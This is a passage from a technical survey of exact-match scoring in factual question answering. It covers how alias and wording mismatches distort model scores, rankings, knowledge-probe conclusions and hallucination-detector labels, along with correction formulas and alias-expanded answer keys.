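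That last figure is doubtful. The same paper reports that string matching rarely accepts an answer that people reject, and its statistics on reply-by-reply agreement imply a human score for Bing Chat closer to 90 per cent. Two of its tables also show different human scores for GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, 65.1 per cent in one and 70.3 in the other. The two tables differ by only slightly more than a percentage point for DPR with FiD, so that result is more reliable than any ranking of the five systems.

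All these systems are now obsolete, so the exact size of the errors in their scores is a poor guide to current models. The tendency of exact match to miss more right answers as models write more freely is more likely to last.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, repeated the comparison with eight open-weight models from the Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The models answered questions about passages they were given, so the test doesn't measure stored knowledge, but it shows how newer models fare when scoring requires a bare string. People marked 1,288 replies to 161 questions. Averaged over models, the correlation with the human marks was 0.22 for exact match and 0.85 for the best language model grader, Qwen 2.5 72B.

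The errors affected some models much more than others. On Quoref, a set of questions about who or what a passage refers to, Mixtral 8x7B scored 13.9 per cent under exact match and 81.2 per cent under the Qwen grader, while Gemma 2 27B went from 58.6 to 80.5. Mixtral ranked seventh of the eight models under exact match and third under the grader. On DROP, where many answers are numbers, Gemma 2 27B led under exact match with 45.6 per cent, compared with 34.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. Under the grader, Llama scored 83.3 per cent and Gemma 75.3. Ho and colleagues note that models often lost the point by adding a unit or a percent sign, as in "93.5%" where the answer key had "93.5".

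Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found much smaller gaps in a closed-book test, reported in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*. They asked six models 898 PopQA questions about people, places and things, in ten languages, and told each model to reply with only the entity's name in the language of the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged whether the reply and the answer key named the same entity. Because few replies were full sentences, the remaining gaps came largely from differences in spelling, transliteration and inflection, and from alternative names.

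In English the grader's scores were on average 3.5 points higher than exact match. The averages for the other languages were:

| Language | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|
| German | 3.5 |
| French | 4.0 |
| Turkish | 5.0 |
| Chinese | 5.3 |
| Japanese | 5.4 |
| Afrikaans | 6.5 |
| Bengali | 6.6 |
| Swahili | 7.3 |
| Icelandic | 8.1 |

A gap of a few points between the grader's score and the exact-match score matters more when the score is low. Aya Expanse 8B scored 10.1 per cent in Bengali according to the grader but only 1.6 per cent under exact match, a gap of 8.5 points. The gap also varies by language, which distorts comparisons between languages. According to the grader, GPT-4o mini scored 52.7 per cent in English and 41.0 per cent in Icelandic, a difference of 11.7 points. Under exact match the difference grows to 19.0 points, so a researcher who relied on it would conclude that the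 model's knowledge was much more uneven between the two languages than it was.

Within each language, exact match ranked the models almost the same way as the grader did. Subtracting the reported gaps from the grader's scores gives each model's exact-match score in each language, and only three of the 150 pairs of models change order. In Turkish, for example, Aya leads Llama 3.1 8B by 2.8 points under the grader but trails it by 0.9 under exact match. Some of each gap may be the grader's own error, since the grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is itself a model and was one of the six tested. The grader could also give credit for the right entity in the wrong language, which exact match would reject.

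### Aliases or wordiness

Exact match can mark a right answer wrong because it uses another name or because it comes inside a sentence. Most studies report the two together, but *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain* (El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues, 2024) lets us separate them, at least roughly. It tests eight models with two to eight billion parameters on 8,920 new questions about laws and court cases, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a case or which jurisdiction a law applies to.

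They scored every reply in three ways. Exact match accepted only the answer's main name in Wikidata. Alias match also accepted any alternative name listed there, such as "U.S.A." for "United States of America". Containment match accepted any reply that contained one of these names. The table gives precision, the share of answered questions that each rule counted as right, for prompts that included five worked examples and allowed "I don't know" as an answer.

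| Model | Exact match (%) | Alias match (%) | Containment match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | 35.6 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.1 | 11.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.1 | 58.2 | 62.6 |
| RecurrentGemma 2B | 33.6 | 45.8 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 25.0 | 45.3 | 65.8 |

SaulLM's score rises by 45.6 points between the strictest rule and the loosest, and 37.6 of those points come from accepting aliases. Mistral's rises by 54.9 points, of which aliases account for 3.0. Adding aliases to the answer key would therefore recover most of the points SaulLM loses under the strictest rule, but almost none of Mistral's, which can be recovered only by a rule that finds a name in a longer reply. Mistral ranks last of the eight models under exact match and third under containment.

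The split between aliases and wordiness depends on the order of the steps. A reply with an alias inside a sentence fails the alias test and passes only the containment test, so it is counted under wordiness even though it had both problems. Mistral may therefore have used aliases as often as SaulLM did. The figures measure how much each fix would achieve if researchers made them in this order, not how often each problem occurred.

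The same model can have either problem, depending on the prompt. Without worked examples or permission to abstain, SaulLM's precision was 0.8 per cent under exact match, 2.2 per cent with aliases and 60.9 per cent under containment. With worked examples, it answered with a name, and the remaining mismatches were mostly over which name it used.

SaulLM is Mistral 7B with further training on legal text, so comparing the two should show what that training added. When the prompt includes worked examples and no instruction to abstain, SaulLM scores 30.0 per cent under exact match and Mistral 7B scores 4.0. That 26-point lead shrinks to 2.9 points (62.9 to 60.0) under containment, which accepts other names and longer replies.

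Aliases can also distort a comparison between models that aren't wordy. In the table, RecurrentGemma leads Llama 3 by 1.5 points under exact match, but accepting aliases puts Llama 3 ahead by 12.4 points. Switching to containment then adds about the same to both, 4.4 points for Llama 3 and 5.0 for RecurrentGemma. Both models were giving short answers, but Llama 3 more often used a name other than Wikidata's main one.

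Two features of this study limit what we can conclude from its figures. More than a third of the questions ask about jurisdiction, where the United States is a common answer, so a model that habitually writes "USA" could lose many points for that alone. Containment can also mark a wrong reply as right. El Hamdani and colleagues give the example of a reply that a case "applies to the state of Louisiana, United States", which is wrong but contains the reference answer "United States". They inspected such replies and added rules to catch them, but nobody marked the whole set by hand.

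### From scoring errors to rankings

The effect on a ranking follows from a short formula. Let $p$ be a model's true accuracy, $s$ the scorer's sensitivity on that model's answers, and $f$ the false-positive rate, meaning the share of the model's wrong answers that the scorer accepts. A share $p$ of the replies is right, and the scorer accepts a fraction $s$ of those. A share $1-p$ is wrong, and it accepts a fraction $f$ of those. The observed score $o$ is therefore

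$$o = p\,s + (1-p)\,f$$

Solving for $p$ gives the true accuracy, provided that $s$ is greater than $f$:

$$p = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) use this correction for language model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They credit it to Rogan and Gladen, who used it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it makes mistakes. The algebra doesn't depend on the kind of scorer, so the correction applies equally to string matching.

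The observed score is too high when the true accuracy $p$ is below $f/(f + 1 - s)$ and too low when $p$ is above it. Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader with $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$, which overstates the accuracy of every model whose true accuracy is below 75 per cent. Exact match has a very small $f$, so its threshold is much lower. If $s = 0.75$ and $f = 0.01$, the threshold is just under 4 per cent, and exact match understates the accuracy of every model above it.

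With $f$ near zero, the observed score is simply $p \times s$. Suppose model A is truly better than model B. Exact match keeps them in the right order only if

$$\frac{p_A}{p_B} > \frac{s_B}{s_A}$$

Exact match ranks two models correctly only if the better model's advantage in accuracy, as a ratio, is larger than any advantage the other model has in sensitivity ($s$), the share of right answers that are marked right. If both models have the same sensitivity, their order always stays the same, but the gap shrinks. With $s = 0.75$ for both, a true lead of 8 points appears as 6.

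DPR and few-shot InstructGPT do not meet this condition. InstructGPT's human score is 75.8/58.8, or 1.29, times DPR's. But exact match accepts about 0.78 of DPR's right answers and only 0.45 of InstructGPT's, which favours DPR by a factor of about 1.75. The observed scores are $58.8 \times 0.78 \approx 45.9$ for DPR and $75.8 \times 0.447 \approx 33.9$ for InstructGPT. Exact match therefore turns InstructGPT's true lead of 17 points into a 12-point lead for DPR.

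The observed difference also splits exactly into a part due to knowledge and a part due to scoring:

$$o_A - o_B = \bar{s}\,(p_A - p_B) + \bar{p}\,(s_A - s_B)$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{p}$ are the averages for the two models. For InstructGPT minus DPR, the first term is about +10.4 points and the second about −22.4, which sum to the observed −12.0. InstructGPT would have needed a sensitivity of about 0.61 to tie with DPR.

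Over all 12 entries, Kamalloo and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.23 between the exact-match ranking and the human one. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The two rankings agree on 39 of the 66 pairs and disagree on 24, and the other three are ties.

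Most of the disagreement behind the low tau of 0.23 comes from InstructGPT. Seventeen of the 24 reversed pairs involve one of its two runs. Exact match ranks the ten other systems more reliably, agreeing with the judges on 36 of 45 pairs and disagreeing on seven, which gives a tau of 0.64. The largest true difference that it reversed in that group was 6 points, between FiD-KD and EviGen.

The sample was also small. The judges ranked few-shot InstructGPT first by 2.7 points, or about eight of the 301 questions, so its first place is uncertain. Its lead over DPR is about 51 questions, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

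EfficientQA fits the same account. The sensitivities of its eight systems, estimated in the same way, range from about 0.76 to 0.85. Only two of the 28 pairs change order between exact match and the raters' judgments, giving a tau of 0.86. One pair was the top two systems, which were 0.11 points apart under exact match. The other was a system from Naver and one from University College London and Facebook. Naver's system trailed by 1.4 points under exact match but led by 2.8 according to the raters. The University College London and Facebook system returned answers from a stored collection that included Natural Questions, which probably helped it match the answer key's wording.

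### Where rankings have held

Kamalloo and colleagues also provide good evidence for string matching. They tested seven of their models on CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 questions whose answer keys are regular expressions instead of fixed strings. Its compilers had removed ambiguous and outdated questions by hand. Human judges still gave scores 9.9 points higher on average than matching did, but the models stayed in the same order, apart from the two InstructGPT runs. The better keys and cleaner questions reduced how much sensitivity could vary between models.

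Regular expressions didn't remove the problem for InstructGPT. Under them, the best system was LCCmain2002, an entry from the original 2002 competition, with 88.1 per cent. Few-shot InstructGPT passed it only when people marked the answers, reaching 92 per cent. That comparison is uneven, since the judges seem to have marked only the newer models' answers, and human marking might have raised LCCmain2002's score too.

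Exact match may reject almost no right answers when the form of the answer is tightly constrained. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCoQA*, tested four models on questions about Chinese property listings, which the models answered by querying a database and a map service. Exact match and a language model grader gave scores within 0.31 points of each other for every model and ranked the four identically. The strongest model scored 82.60 per cent with one method and 82.29 per cent with the other. The test doesn't probe what models know, and its answers are numbers or items from a table, which have few synonyms. Some of the agreement may also come from offsetting errors, because Zhang and colleagues found that the grader rejected some correct lists in a different order and accepted some lists where the question asked for a count. They concluded that exact match was the more reliable method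 for their data.

*Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025) uses a looser string rule, which accepts a reply if the reference answer occurs in its first 50 tokens. This rule generally gave lower scores than a language model grader, especially when the prompt contained no worked examples, but both led to the same conclusions about which systems were better.

*CUS-QA* (2025), a dataset of questions about local knowledge, found very high correlations between most automatic scores and human judgement when it compared whole systems on text questions. It suggests this is because many of the answers are names, for which the exact string matters more than it does in translation or summarisation. On questions about images, the correlations fell sharply for every kind of score except those from language model graders. Even when the correlation across systems is high, many individual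 replies can be marked wrongly, because errors that affect all systems alike don't change how the systems compare.

### When the errors cancel

These results are consistent, given what the models in each comparison had in common. Exact match ranks models correctly only if it accepts a similar share of each model's right answers, or if the models' true accuracies are far apart.

Sensitivity is likely to be similar when the models write answers of the same length and form. Asking for a bare name helps, as it did in the PopQA comparison, and so do worked examples, but neither is a guarantee. Few-shot InstructGPT was given 64 examples, and exact match still marked more than half of its right answers wrong. The models should also name things in similar ways, which SaulLM, Llama 3 and RecurrentGemma did not, and answer in the same language. Comparisons are least reliable between a chat model and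 a system that copies text, or between a model before and after training that changes its style.

A gap in the answer key can mark right answers wrong without changing how models rank. If the key omits "Jicheng" as a former name of Beijing, every model that gives that answer loses the point. This changes the ranking only if some models favour the missing name and others favour a listed one. Some models also give wordy answers, and the marking errors this causes tend to recur across the whole test, so adding questions doesn't average them out.

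The gap in true accuracy needed to guarantee that two systems keep their order depends on how much their sensitivity varies, meaning the share of right answers that exact match marks as right. Among the ten document-based systems in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, the highest sensitivity was about 1.12 times the lowest. If sensitivity varies no more than that, a system with a true accuracy of 65 per cent can't outscore one with 73 per cent or more. A lead of one or two points under exact match, the size of many published improvements, could easily come from scoring alone.

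False positives have to cancel too. If $s$ and $f$ are the same for every model, the observed difference is $(s-f)(p_A - p_B)$, and the ranking is preserved. The condition on $f$ is easy to meet under exact match, where $f$ is close to zero. Under containment match, $f$ is higher for models that list several guesses, so the false positives don't cancel.

When sensitivity may differ, researchers can measure it by marking a sample of each model's replies by hand. For exact match it is enough to check the rejected ones, as Roberts and colleagues did. If a fraction $r$ of the rejected replies are right, and exact match accepts no wrong ones, then

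$$p = o + (1-o)\,r$$

With an observed score of 36 per cent and $r = 40/150$, as in the T5 check, $p$ is about 53 per cent before unanswerable questions are removed. A sample of 150 gives a 95 per cent margin of error of about 7 points on $r$, and so about 4.5 points on $p$. This is precise enough to show that the exact-match score was far too low, but not to distinguish two models a few points apart.

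For the general case, Lee and colleagues derive the approximate variance of the corrected score:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{\dfrac{o(1-o)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test questions, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and right replies in the hand-marked sample. The first term in the numerator is the uncertainty of the test score, and the other two come from estimating $f$ and $s$. In one of their examples, with $s = 0.9$, $f = 0.3$ and an observed score of 30 per cent, it takes about 200 hand-marked replies to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited test questions.

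When the scorer is poor, the denominator is small, so the correction magnifies any error in the observed score. For zero-shot InstructGPT, where $s$ is about 0.18 and $f$ is near zero, the error grows more than fivefold. In that case, it is simpler to change the scorer or the prompt.

Correcting a model's score also requires that model's own sensitivity. Dividing by DPR's value of 0.78 would raise few-shot InstructGPT from 33.9 to only about 43 per cent, but the judges gave it 75.8. Using one value for every model would also leave DPR in front, because dividing all the scores by the same number can't change their order.

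## What a failed match shows about what a model knows

Researchers run knowledge probes to find out what a model has stored, and a low score tempts them to conclude that facts are missing. For a single fact, the argument goes:

1. The model did not produce an accepted string.
2. A model that knew the fact would have produced one.
3. Therefore, the model does not know the fact.

A program can easily check the first premise by comparing the strings. The second premise, a claim about how models behave, is often false.

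### LAMA's definition and the second premise

Petroni and colleagues took a model to know a fact if it could fill in the missing object. Read literally, this makes a correct prediction sufficient for knowledge, while the second premise also makes it necessary. Definitions often use "if" to mean "if and only if", and a reader can easily take a P@1 of 32.3 per cent to mean that BERT-large lacked the other 67.7 per cent of the facts.

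LAMA's results count against reading a failed match as proof that the model doesn't know the fact. The correct object was among BERT's 100 highest-ranked tokens about 80 per cent of the time, and Petroni and colleagues pointed out that another system could still use a correct answer that ranks high but not first. But a high rank alone is weak evidence of knowledge, because BERT-large usually predicted the right type of word, such as a city for a birthplace, even when it chose the wrong one.

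A model that has stored a fact can still fail to produce an accepted string for at least four reasons:

| Reason for the failure | Example | Would a perfect scorer fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Another surface form | The model writes "dogs" and the key has "dog" | Yes |
| Extra text | The model puts the right name inside a sentence | Yes |
| Unlucky wording of the question | The model answers one version correctly but not another | No |
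| Failure to recall a stored fact | The model can complete the sentence it learned but can't answer a question about it | No |

The "dogs" example comes from LAMA. Asked to complete "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", BERT-large gave "dogs" a probability of about 74 per cent and "dog" about 9 per cent, so it scored zero. A scorer that treated the two as the same answer would have marked it correct. But if the wording of the question or a failure of recall leads the model to a wrong answer, even a perfect scorer will correctly mark it wrong.

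A researcher could make the second premise true by defining knowledge as the ability to answer the question when asked. With a perfect scorer, the argument would then hold, but its conclusion would mean little more than that the model gave a wrong answer. The researcher still would not know whether the fact is missing from the model's parameters, which is what a knowledge probe is meant to estimate.

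Question wording may matter less for recent models than it did for the models tested with LAMA. Petroni and colleagues found that some templates worked better than others for some relations. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) compared questions that closely followed a source text with more natural versions, and found no significant effect in 104 statistical tests across 13 models. These tests compared overall performance, so models' answers about some individual facts may still depend on the wording.

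### Facts that models store but do not recall

Calderon and colleagues designed their study to distinguish facts that a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. Two of the ten questions test storage by recreating the conditions of training. The model receives the original text leading up to the answer, then either completes the sentence or answers a question about it.

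Four other questions test recall without the passage. Two direct questions ask for the object of the fact, and two reverse questions ask for its subject. If the fact is that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The remaining four questions are multiple-choice versions.

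Each model answered every question eight times. A language model graded the replies on meaning, so synonyms are unlikely to explain the failures. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable replies were right. It was counted as having stored a fact if it passed either storage test, and as knowing the fact if it passed all four recall questions.

By this measure, leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. They failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they answered without reasoning first, and 11 or 12 per cent when they reasoned. Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. Gemma 3 1B lacked 85 per cent of the facts, compared with 23 per cent for the 27B version.

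Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5 per cent of the facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3 per cent of the obscure facts it had stored and 84.6 per cent of the popular ones. Many of its wrong answers about obscure subjects therefore involved facts it had stored but didn't recall.

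The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall, because a model needs to pass only one of two storage tests but all four recall questions. An ordinary probe asks in only one direction, and on direct questions alone GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of the facts it had stored. The passage might also help a model guess the answer, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts. One result suggests their storage test does measure something real. In the models designed for reasoning, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, but at most 20 per cent of those they had not stored.

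A perfect scorer would help only a little here. Suppose a model has stored 95 facts out of 100 and recalls 70 per cent of them, and the scorer's sensitivity is 0.75. Ignoring lucky guesses, the scorer accepts about 50 replies. Of the 50 it rejects, about 45 concern facts that the model has stored. A perfect scorer would reject only 33.5, but 28.5 of those would still concern stored facts. The share of failures that reflect a missing fact would therefore rise only from 10 to 15 per cent. For a model like Gemma 3 1B, which has stored few of the facts, a failure is much better evidence that the fact is missing.

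*On the Tip of the Tongue* examines where in the answer recall fails. It gave 16 open-weight models the first token of the reference answer and let them write the rest. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this cue corrected between 22 and 49 per cent of each model's errors. It also made some right answers wrong, from 4 per cent of them for Llama 3.1 70B to 37 per cent for the smallest Gemma model. A random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 points on average, so the gain depends on which token the model receives.

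Because the cue is also a hint, a model told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" might guess Paris without having stored the fact. To test this, the study used questions where the correct start was not among the model's own likely choices. It gave four models either the correct start or an incorrect one of the same type and similar prior probability, such as "L" for London. The models changed their answers about equally often after either cue, but continued more confidently after the correct one in 60 to 67 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The models seem to have stored something about many of these answers, but this preference for the correct cue is too weak to show that every corrected error was a failure of recall.

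Repeated attempts without a cue give further evidence that a model may know an answer it failed to give. When Llama 3.1 70B reasoned through each question 16 times, it reached the right answer at least once for 62 per cent of the errors that the cue had corrected, and for 47 per cent of all its errors. Some of these right answers may be guesses, since 16 attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly.

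A cue could raise a score by steering the model towards the name in the answer key. If the key has "New York City" and the model would have written "NYC", starting the reply with "New" could turn a false negative into a match without improving recall. This would be a serious problem under exact match, but the study's main results come from a language model grader that sees the listed aliases. An author also checked 200 of the grader's verdicts on Llama 3.1 8B's replies and disagreed with 14. In 13 of these, the grader had rejected a right answer, and nine of the 13 were replies to cues. The average gain from cueing was 23.1 points with the hand-checked labels and 20.1 with the grader's, so errors over names probably did not create the effect.

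Another way to look for unrecalled facts is to ask whether a model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure knowledge of a fact by pairing every right answer with every plausible wrong one:

$$K_q = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

The right answers include other names for the same thing, so full knowledge means scoring both "NYC" and "New York City" above every wrong answer. The score can be the probability that the model would write the answer, or it can come from a small classifier applied to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing the text.

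One question asks who makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma 2 9B had two right candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. It gave "BMW" a probability of 76 per cent, perhaps because BMW makes an engine called the B58. Ranking by probability put the right answer first in only three of the eight pairs, so $K_q$ was 0.375. The classifier put the right answer first in all eight.

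Across three models and about 1,700 questions, the classifier found on average 40 per cent more knowledge than the best measure based on the models' output probabilities. For about 7 per cent of the questions, it ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though none of 1,000 sampled replies had been right. A language model judged whether replies were correct, so it is unlikely that right answers were marked wrong for using alternative names. However, recognising a supplied answer is easier than recalling it, and the classifier may have succeeded partly by detecting general signs of plausibility.

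The study also shows that an answer's wording can hide what a model knows when researchers look only at probabilities. For some questions, the model gave other names for the right answer a higher probability than every wrong answer, but gave the reference answer's wording a lower probability than a wrong answer. A researcher who checked only the reference wording would conclude that the model preferred a wrong answer.

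### What a lower bound allows

Petroni and colleagues accepted that a different template could produce a better score, but replied that LAMA measures a lower bound on what a model knows. They compared the model to a conventional database, which researchers also query in only one way. A database that stores a relation as "works-For" returns nothing when a user asks for "is-working-for", even though it holds the fact.

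The same defence works for the wording of answers if the scorer rarely accepts a wrong reply, because its score will then be no higher than the share of questions the model answered correctly. The comparison with a database fits less well, because a badly worded query may produce no right answer, whereas a model that writes "dogs" for "dog" has given the right answer and the scorer marks it wrong.

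LAMA was also more lenient about names when testing its conventional fact-extraction system than when testing BERT-large. The system scored 33.8 per cent on T-REx with an oracle that identified people, places and things for it, but 6.1 per cent with exact string matching instead. Names don't explain the whole difference, because the oracle could also give credit when the system had extracted the wrong subject or object.

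An exact-match score is a lower bound on the number of right answers, but some right answers are guesses, such as the most common object for a relation. A lower bound on the number of stored facts therefore has to allow for guessing.

With that caution, an exact-match score can serve as a lower bound, supporting claims that a model knows at least a certain share of the facts. If $o$ is the observed score and $p$ the true accuracy, then $p \geq o$ and $1-p \leq 1-o$, so the share of failed matches is an upper limit on the share of wrong answers. Reporting this limit as a hallucination rate can greatly exaggerate how often a model states something false. Few-shot InstructGPT failed to match on 66.1 per cent of Kamalloo and colleagues' questions, but human judges found only 24.2 per cent of its answers wrong.

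Differences between models are harder still. Two lower bounds, $p_A \geq o_A$ and $p_B \geq o_B$, imply only that

$$o_A - 1 \;\leq\; p_A - p_B \;\leq\; 1 - o_B$$

DPR's exact-match score was 45.9 per cent, and few-shot InstructGPT's was 33.9 per cent. These scores are only lower bounds on accuracy, so they don't show which system was better. The true difference could lie anywhere from 54.1 points in InstructGPT's favour to 66.1 points in DPR's.

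A low score is more convincing evidence that a model lacks knowledge when a suitable control scores much higher on the same test. *Knowledgeless Language Models* compares a model trained on anonymised text with a matching model trained on ordinary text. The matching model scores much higher on LAMA, which shows that the same templates and answer key can detect many of these facts when a model has learned them. Without that comparison, the first model's low score could have come from a poor test.

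### When a failed match becomes a label

Researchers also use matching to label replies as right or wrong, then train or test other systems on those labels. A hallucination detector, for example, estimates how likely a reply is to be false. If exact match supplies the labels, a right answer that uses an unlisted name is labeled a hallucination. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) trains classifiers on labels from either exact match or ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share.

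Detectors usually receive a score called AUROC. It is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong reply as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Let $A$ be the AUROC with correct labels, and let $b$ be the share of rejected replies that are really wrong. Suppose that exact match accepts no wrong replies, and that the detector gives similar scores to the right answers it accepts and the right answers it rejects. Then the measured value is

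$$A_{\text{obs}} = \tfrac{1}{2} + b\left(A - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Only a fraction $b$ of the pairs contain one right and one wrong reply. In the others, both replies are right, and the detector can do no better than chance. For few-shot InstructGPT, $b$ is 24.2/66.1, or about 0.37, so a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 would appear to score only 0.61.

Labelling errors unrelated to a detector's scores make every detector look worse without systematically favouring any of them. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show that the comparison becomes unfair when the errors correlate with a detector's scores. Length is a common cause. If a scorer wrongly rejects long replies and a detector also flags them, the detector gets credit for predicting the scorer's mistakes.

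One study tested eight detection methods with seven ways of labelling answers as correct or incorrect, and the ranking of the methods changed with the labels. Reply length alone was a competitive detector under several word-overlap and similarity scores, but it came last when language models judged correctness. On 450 replies that people also marked, the language model judges agreed best with the human marks.

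*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how much a hallucination detector's score can change when the answers are relabelled. It first labelled answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with ROUGE-L, counting any answer that scored below 0.3 as a hallucination, and then relabelled them with GPT-4o mini. One detector used perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to its own words. On Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, this detector's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31 per cent. The paper reports the drop as 45.9 per cent because it divides the loss by the new score instead of the original.

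Answers longer than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE-L threshold, whether or not they were right. In a further test, repeating sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised the detector's AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964, even though the repetition added no information.

The size of the problem varied between models. For Llama, the perplexity detector's average AUROC was 0.715 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.725 with the language model's labels. Another detector improved from 0.547 to 0.617. Worked examples in the prompt usually reduced the gaps, probably because they made the answers resemble the reference answers more closely. *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026) also reports strong results for its detection method under several kinds of labels, including ROUGE-L. These studies tested overlap scores rather than exact match. Exact match should be even more sensitive to length,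 since one extra word can make an answer fail.

False negatives can also affect classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether its answer is right. A classifier trained on exact-match labels may partly learn to predict whether the model will use the answer key's wording. *DRIFT* (2026) labels answers with GPT-4o because string matching is considered unreliable in that paper. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) also uses a language model to label answers, so that "the FBI" counts as "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

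Labelling errors don't always change a study's conclusion. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained classifiers on the activations of two Qwen3 models as they solved maths problems. For the 8B model, the classifier missed 81 per cent of the wrong solutions that one step had made unrecoverable and 47 per cent of those where another attempt would have succeeded. The labels contained grading errors, but after these were corrected, the classifier still missed unrecoverable failures more often.

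In that study, even a correct label of "wrong" did not show whether the model could solve the problem on another attempt. Likewise, a failed match in a knowledge probe can mean either that the model lacks the fact or that it has stored the fact but did not recall it.

When exact match supplies the reward in reinforcement learning, a right answer under an unlisted name can get no more reward than a wrong one, so training encourages the model to use the names and format in the answer key. In Ma and Hewitt's experiment on TriviaQA, the exact-match score rose from 61 to 91 per cent of the score on their looser measure. A failed match therefore became better evidence that the model's answer was wrong, but it still did not show whether the model had stored the fact.

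## Adding synonyms and aliases to the answer key

One remedy keeps exact match and enlarges the accepted set, for example by listing "PSG" beside "Paris Saint-Germain". Matching any one string is enough, so a longer key can never lower a score. If the set $A'$ contains everything in $A$, then

$$\mathrm{EM}(\hat{y}, A') \geq \mathrm{EM}(\hat{y}, A)$$

A higher score doesn't show that a longer answer key is better. Si and colleagues object to their own method on the grounds that a key listing every possible string would give every model full marks. A longer key is an improvement only if the additional answers it accepts are correct.

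### Aliases from a knowledge base

Si and colleagues took most of their aliases from Freebase, a large database of facts about people, places and things. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Look up the reference answer in Freebase.
2. If it has an entry, add all its listed aliases to the accepted set. For "Sun Life Stadium" these include "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Pro Player Park" and "Land Shark Stadium".
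3. Score the system's answer by exact match against the enlarged set.

For TriviaQA, they used aliases that the dataset's makers had already collected from Wikipedia. The system they tested retrieves passages with DPR and picks out an answer with BERT. From each dataset, they then read 50 answers that had failed under the old key but passed under the new one.

| | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
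|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers with known aliases | 71.6% | 88.0% | 32.2% |
| Accepted answers per question, before | 1.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Accepted answers per question, after | 13.04 | 14.03 | 5.60 |
| Exact match, before | 34.9% | 49.9% | 18.9% |
| Exact match, after | 36.4% | 54.7% | 19.6% |
| Newly accepted answers that were right, out of 50 | 48 | 50 | 47 |

Almost all the extra answers that the longer keys accepted were correct. But on Natural Questions the score rose by only 1.5 points, even though the set of accepted answers grew more than sevenfold. Human marking by Kamalloo and colleagues suggests why. It raised DPR's score by 12.9 points, but across all their systems, different names for the same thing made up only 9.3 per cent of the correct answers that exact match had rejected. Aliases can't fix the other kinds of mismatch, and 9.3 per cent of 12.9 points is 1.2 points,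 so a gain of 1.5 is about what a good alias list should achieve.

*FactNet* (2026), which links database facts to the Wikipedia text that states them, reports a similar pattern in an audit of links its program missed. The main cause was paraphrase in 46 per cent of cases and a missing alias in 19 per cent.

SQuAD gained least from the added aliases because only a third of its answers have a database entry. Many of its answers are phrases such as "infrequent rain", which have no catalogued aliases. TriviaQA gained most because 93 per cent of its answers name a particular thing.

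The score also depends on where the aliases come from. In one run on TriviaQA, the same system scored 49.3 per cent with the original answer key, 51.8 with Freebase aliases and 54.1 with Wikipedia aliases.

### Aliases that are wrong for the question

Si and colleagues also used the aliases in training, where they were less reliable. To train a reader, they search for retrieved passages that contain the answer, and the aliases let them count more passages as evidence. Of 50 examples added this way in each dataset, 48 were sound for Natural Questions, 41 for TriviaQA and only 31 for SQuAD. Retraining with the aliases raised the Natural Questions score by 0.9 points even under the original key, but lowered the SQuAD score by 0.6.

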